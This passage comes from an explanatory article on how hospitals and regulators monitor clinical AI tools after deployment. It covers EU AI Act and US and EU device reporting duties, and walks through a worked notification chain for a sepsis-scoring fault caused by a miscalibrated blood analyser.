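The evidence from hospitals is thinner. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI, none of which reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Nearly all had involved doctors during development and testing. The article doesn't name the review, so readers can't check how the studies were chosen. It also claims that oversight "vanishes", which goes further than the finding, because a study can leave out an oversight committee that exists. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support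 Systems*, a review of how clinical staff take part in such projects, found that reporting of their involvement was inconsistent and often selective. The 12 studies don't show that hospitals lack oversight after launch, but they are a reason to ask hospitals what they do at that stage.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has begun looking for a way to measure how AI-enabled devices perform in use. It had authorised about 1,450 of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Most were authorised as substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, which is little indication of how they will perform in a particular hospital three years later.

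On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a patient safety nonprofit, announced that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in the real world. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the work at a conference two weeks earlier. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), he said ECRI would help develop a way to evaluate devices in everyday use and was looking for hospitals to take part. He gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names. As described so far, the contract covers measurement and does not require anyone to tell a nurse that a device has got worse.

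ECRI also invites hospitals and clinicians to report incidents in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error. It investigates the reports and shares its findings with each submitter. This gives nurses a place to report their suspicions, but a hospital that uses the same tool and has reported nothing needs another way to learn of the problem. The FDA's Early Alert programme could help with the most serious problems. ECRI's *FDA expanded its Early Alert pilot communication program for medical devices* explains that the programme aims to tell the public sooner after the FDA first learns of a potentially high-risk problem.

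### What the law requires

The EU AI Act of 2024 divides duties between the provider, which is usually the maker, and the deployer. Its main duties cover high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. For these systems:

- **Instructions (Article 13).** The maker must tell the deployer how accurate the system is, what it is for and which known circumstances could make it unsafe.
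- **Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26).** The maker must design the system so that the people overseeing it can notice anomalies, disregard its output and stop it. The deployer must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
- **Logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26).** The system must record events automatically, and the maker and deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.
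- **Monitoring after sale (Articles 26 and 72).** The maker must collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life. The deployer must monitor the system in use and, if it may present a risk, suspend it and inform the maker or distributor and the national authority.
- **Incident reports (Article 73).** The maker must report serious incidents to the authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them. For medical devices, most of this reporting stays under the existing device rules.

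The Act's original timetable applies these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency patient triage, the original date was 2 August 2026 and the proposed latest date was 2 December 2027. On either timetable, the duties do not yet bind the maker of a sepsis program that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. A hospital should check the current consolidated text before relying on any of these dates.

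Medical device law in the EU and the US already includes its own reporting duties. In the US, some decision support falls outside the legal definition of a device, so these duties don't cover every program on a ward.

| Rule | Who must tell | Who hears | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 20:** correcting a system that breaks the rules | Maker | Distributors and, where applicable, deployers | No fixed number of days |
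| **EU AI Act, Article 26:** serious incident | Deployer | Maker first, then the importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately |
| **EU device rules:** serious incident | Maker | National authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious public health threat |
| **EU device rules:** field safety notice | Maker | Users of the device | Without delay, once the maker takes corrective action |
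| **US device rules:** death or serious injury | Hospital | Maker, and the FDA too for a death | 10 working days |
| **US device rules:** death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | Maker | FDA | 30 days; 5 working days for some urgent cases |

Only the field safety notice is addressed to the person using the device, and it depends on the maker taking corrective action. If the sepsis program misses patients because the hospital installed a new blood analyser, the maker may have nothing to correct and so send no notice.

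In the US, a hospital does not have to report a device malfunction that has caused no death or serious injury. When a death or serious injury does occur, the duty to report begins only once somebody has information that reasonably suggests the device contributed to it. A silent failure can do harm for months before anyone has that information.

Since January 2025, US rules for certified hospital record software have required developers to give users access to information about the predictive tools they supply, including how often someone checks that a tool is still valid. This information describes the checking process but doesn't warn users of a particular failure. The requirement also may not last. ECRI's *AI resources* describes a proposed federal rule, HTI-5, that would remove more than half of the certification criteria, including requirements on clinical decision support.

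Public agencies also leave hospitals to work out how to monitor their AI tools. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review of monitoring methods, notes that the FDA and other agencies stress monitoring but offer little or no guidance on which methods to use.

A hospital can fill some of these gaps by contract. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends agreeing on update policies, access to data and responsibility for adverse events when buying a system. The hospital could also require the maker to report any confirmed fault within one working day, with the affected versions and dates, and to give notice before every update. Advance notice matters more now that makers can get some updates approved ahead of time. FDA guidance from December 2024 lets a maker set out planned changes in its first application, according to *Beyond the Algorithm*,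 an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

### A notification chain for one failure

Suppose the hospital starts using a new blood analyser at 08:00 on Monday, and it reads slightly low. As in the earlier example, the sepsis program then misses two extra patients a day, so the hospital reaches its tolerance of ten at 08:00 on Saturday.

| Time | Who acts | What they do | Whom they tell |
|---|---|---|---|
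| Tuesday 10:00 | Laboratory lead | Runs the same samples through both analysers and finds the new one reading low | The on-call analyst, within an hour |
| Tuesday 13:00 | Analyst | Recalculates last week's scores with lower readings and finds that about 10 of the 60 daily pages would disappear | The medical director at once, or the deputy if there is no reply in 30 minutes |
| Tuesday 14:00 | Medical director | Orders manual screening on every ward | The nurse in charge of each ward, who must confirm within 30 minutes |
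| Tuesday 17:00 | Analyst | Writes up the fault | The program's maker and the analyser's supplier, who warn other hospitals with the same combination |
| Wednesday 14:00 | Ward nurses | Have manual screening running on every ward | The next shift, on the handover sheet |

By Wednesday at 14:00 the fault has lasted 54 hours and caused about 4.5 extra misses, less than half of what the hospital will tolerate. The detection delay, measured up to the call to the medical director, is 29 hours. For 26 of those hours nobody knew about the fault, so faster paging would save little time. Running the paired samples before the new analyser went into use would have prevented almost all of the delay.

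Every step belongs to a role with a deputy, because faults also happen at weekends or, as with Oregon's flu vaccine reminder, while the responsible analyst is on leave. The chain should work in the other direction too. A nurse who is the first to suspect a problem needs one number to call and an answer within a set time, even if the answer is that the program is working.

The hospital also has to decide who may stop the program. Health Data Management points out that somebody has to be responsible for overriding it on the spot, for taking it out of use on a whole unit and for clearing it to return. A nurse should be able to override a score for one patient without asking anyone. The medical director could decide whether to suspend the program for the whole hospital, since suspending it also removes the alerts that still work.

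#### Reviewing past decisions

The hospital should start looking for missed patients on Tuesday afternoon, before anyone repairs the analyser. By 14:00 the program has scored about 500 patients since the fault began. The analyst corrects their blood readings, recalculates the scores and finds about 12 patients who should have triggered a page. Two or three of them probably have sepsis. Doctors immediately see those still in the hospital and telephone those who have gone home. The analyst repeats the search until manual screening covers every ward.

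This works only if the hospital has kept each patient's readings, score and time of scoring. The EU requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which would be long enough here but not for a fault like the one in the Brigham's thyroid reminder, which lasted about 39 months.

The recalculated list shows which patients the program should have flagged, but not whether they were harmed. If a delay harmed someone, a doctor should explain to the patient or family what happened. Agyei proposes a framework that includes communication with patients and a route to redress, but does not present it as a summary of existing law.

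#### Telling users that the fault is fixed

Suppose the laboratory recalibrates the analyser on Thursday. The analyst then needs evidence that the program works again. The number of pages is too weak a signal, because in two days the program would normally send 120, give or take about 11, and with the fault it would send about 100. Running another 40 samples through both analysers and sending test patients through the live program is quicker.

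On Friday the medical director reviews the results and sends a notice to everyone who received the first one:

> The blood analyser fault that had lowered sepsis scores since Monday is fixed. On Thursday, 40 samples gave matching results on the old and new analysers, and all test patients triggered the correct alerts. Stop manual screening at 08:00 on Saturday. Call extension 4410 if a score looks wrong.

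The nurses in charge confirm this notice too. Otherwise one ward might screen by hand for another month, while a second might have stopped on Wednesday after hearing a rumour that the laboratory had fixed the problem.

### The case against telling everyone

Makers argue that they already have enough duties. Industry groups told the FDA that quality-system rules already cover feedback, complaints, faulty products and surveillance after sale, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. ArentFox Schiff adds that regulating AI throughout its life raises barriers to entry and concentrates the market. A small company may struggle to pay for monitoring, while a large one can spread the cost over hundreds of hospitals.

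Existing rules may well be enough for faults that customers notice. But people don't complain about an alert they didn't know they should have received, so complaint handling misses these failures. Hospitals are less satisfied with the existing rules than makers are. The American Hospital Association told the FDA that existing device frameworks do not yet fully account for problems such as model drift.

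A notice takes little effort to send, but acting on it can take many hours of staff time. If manual screening takes five minutes a patient, screening 400 patients takes about 33 hours of nursing time a day. The analyst's three-hour check on Tuesday is therefore worthwhile, because without it every ward would switch to paper checklists over a laboratory discrepancy that affects no alerts. If the check were likely to take days, the hospital would do better to warn the wards provisionally and accept some unnecessary screening.

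Liability is a harder objection. A written notice that a program missed septic patients is useful evidence for anyone who sues, so a hospital's lawyers may prefer that nobody write it. US law protects some reports to patient safety organisations from use in court, and ECRI runs such an organisation with a partner, but a confidential report doesn't help a nurse on the ward. Silence is also a legal risk, since a record that managers knew about a fault for three weeks and told nobody could look worse in court than a prompt warning. Which risk is greater depends on the country and the case. The hospital should agree on the wording of notices with its lawyers in advance, so that legal review doesn't use up the five days.

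The objection about noise holds for notices that go to everyone. If nurses received every maker's bulletin and every analyst's query, they would soon stop reading them. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, says researchers still need to establish which measurements should trigger action, so a hospital can't take its thresholds from a standard. But it can decide who receives a notice by asking what that person would do differently. The analyser fault affects every ward, so every ward is told. Notice of a fault that affects only cancer patients goes to the cancer ward, any other ward treating such patients and the doctors on call. A maker's bulletin about a version the hospital doesn't use goes into a log open to all staff, without paging anyone.
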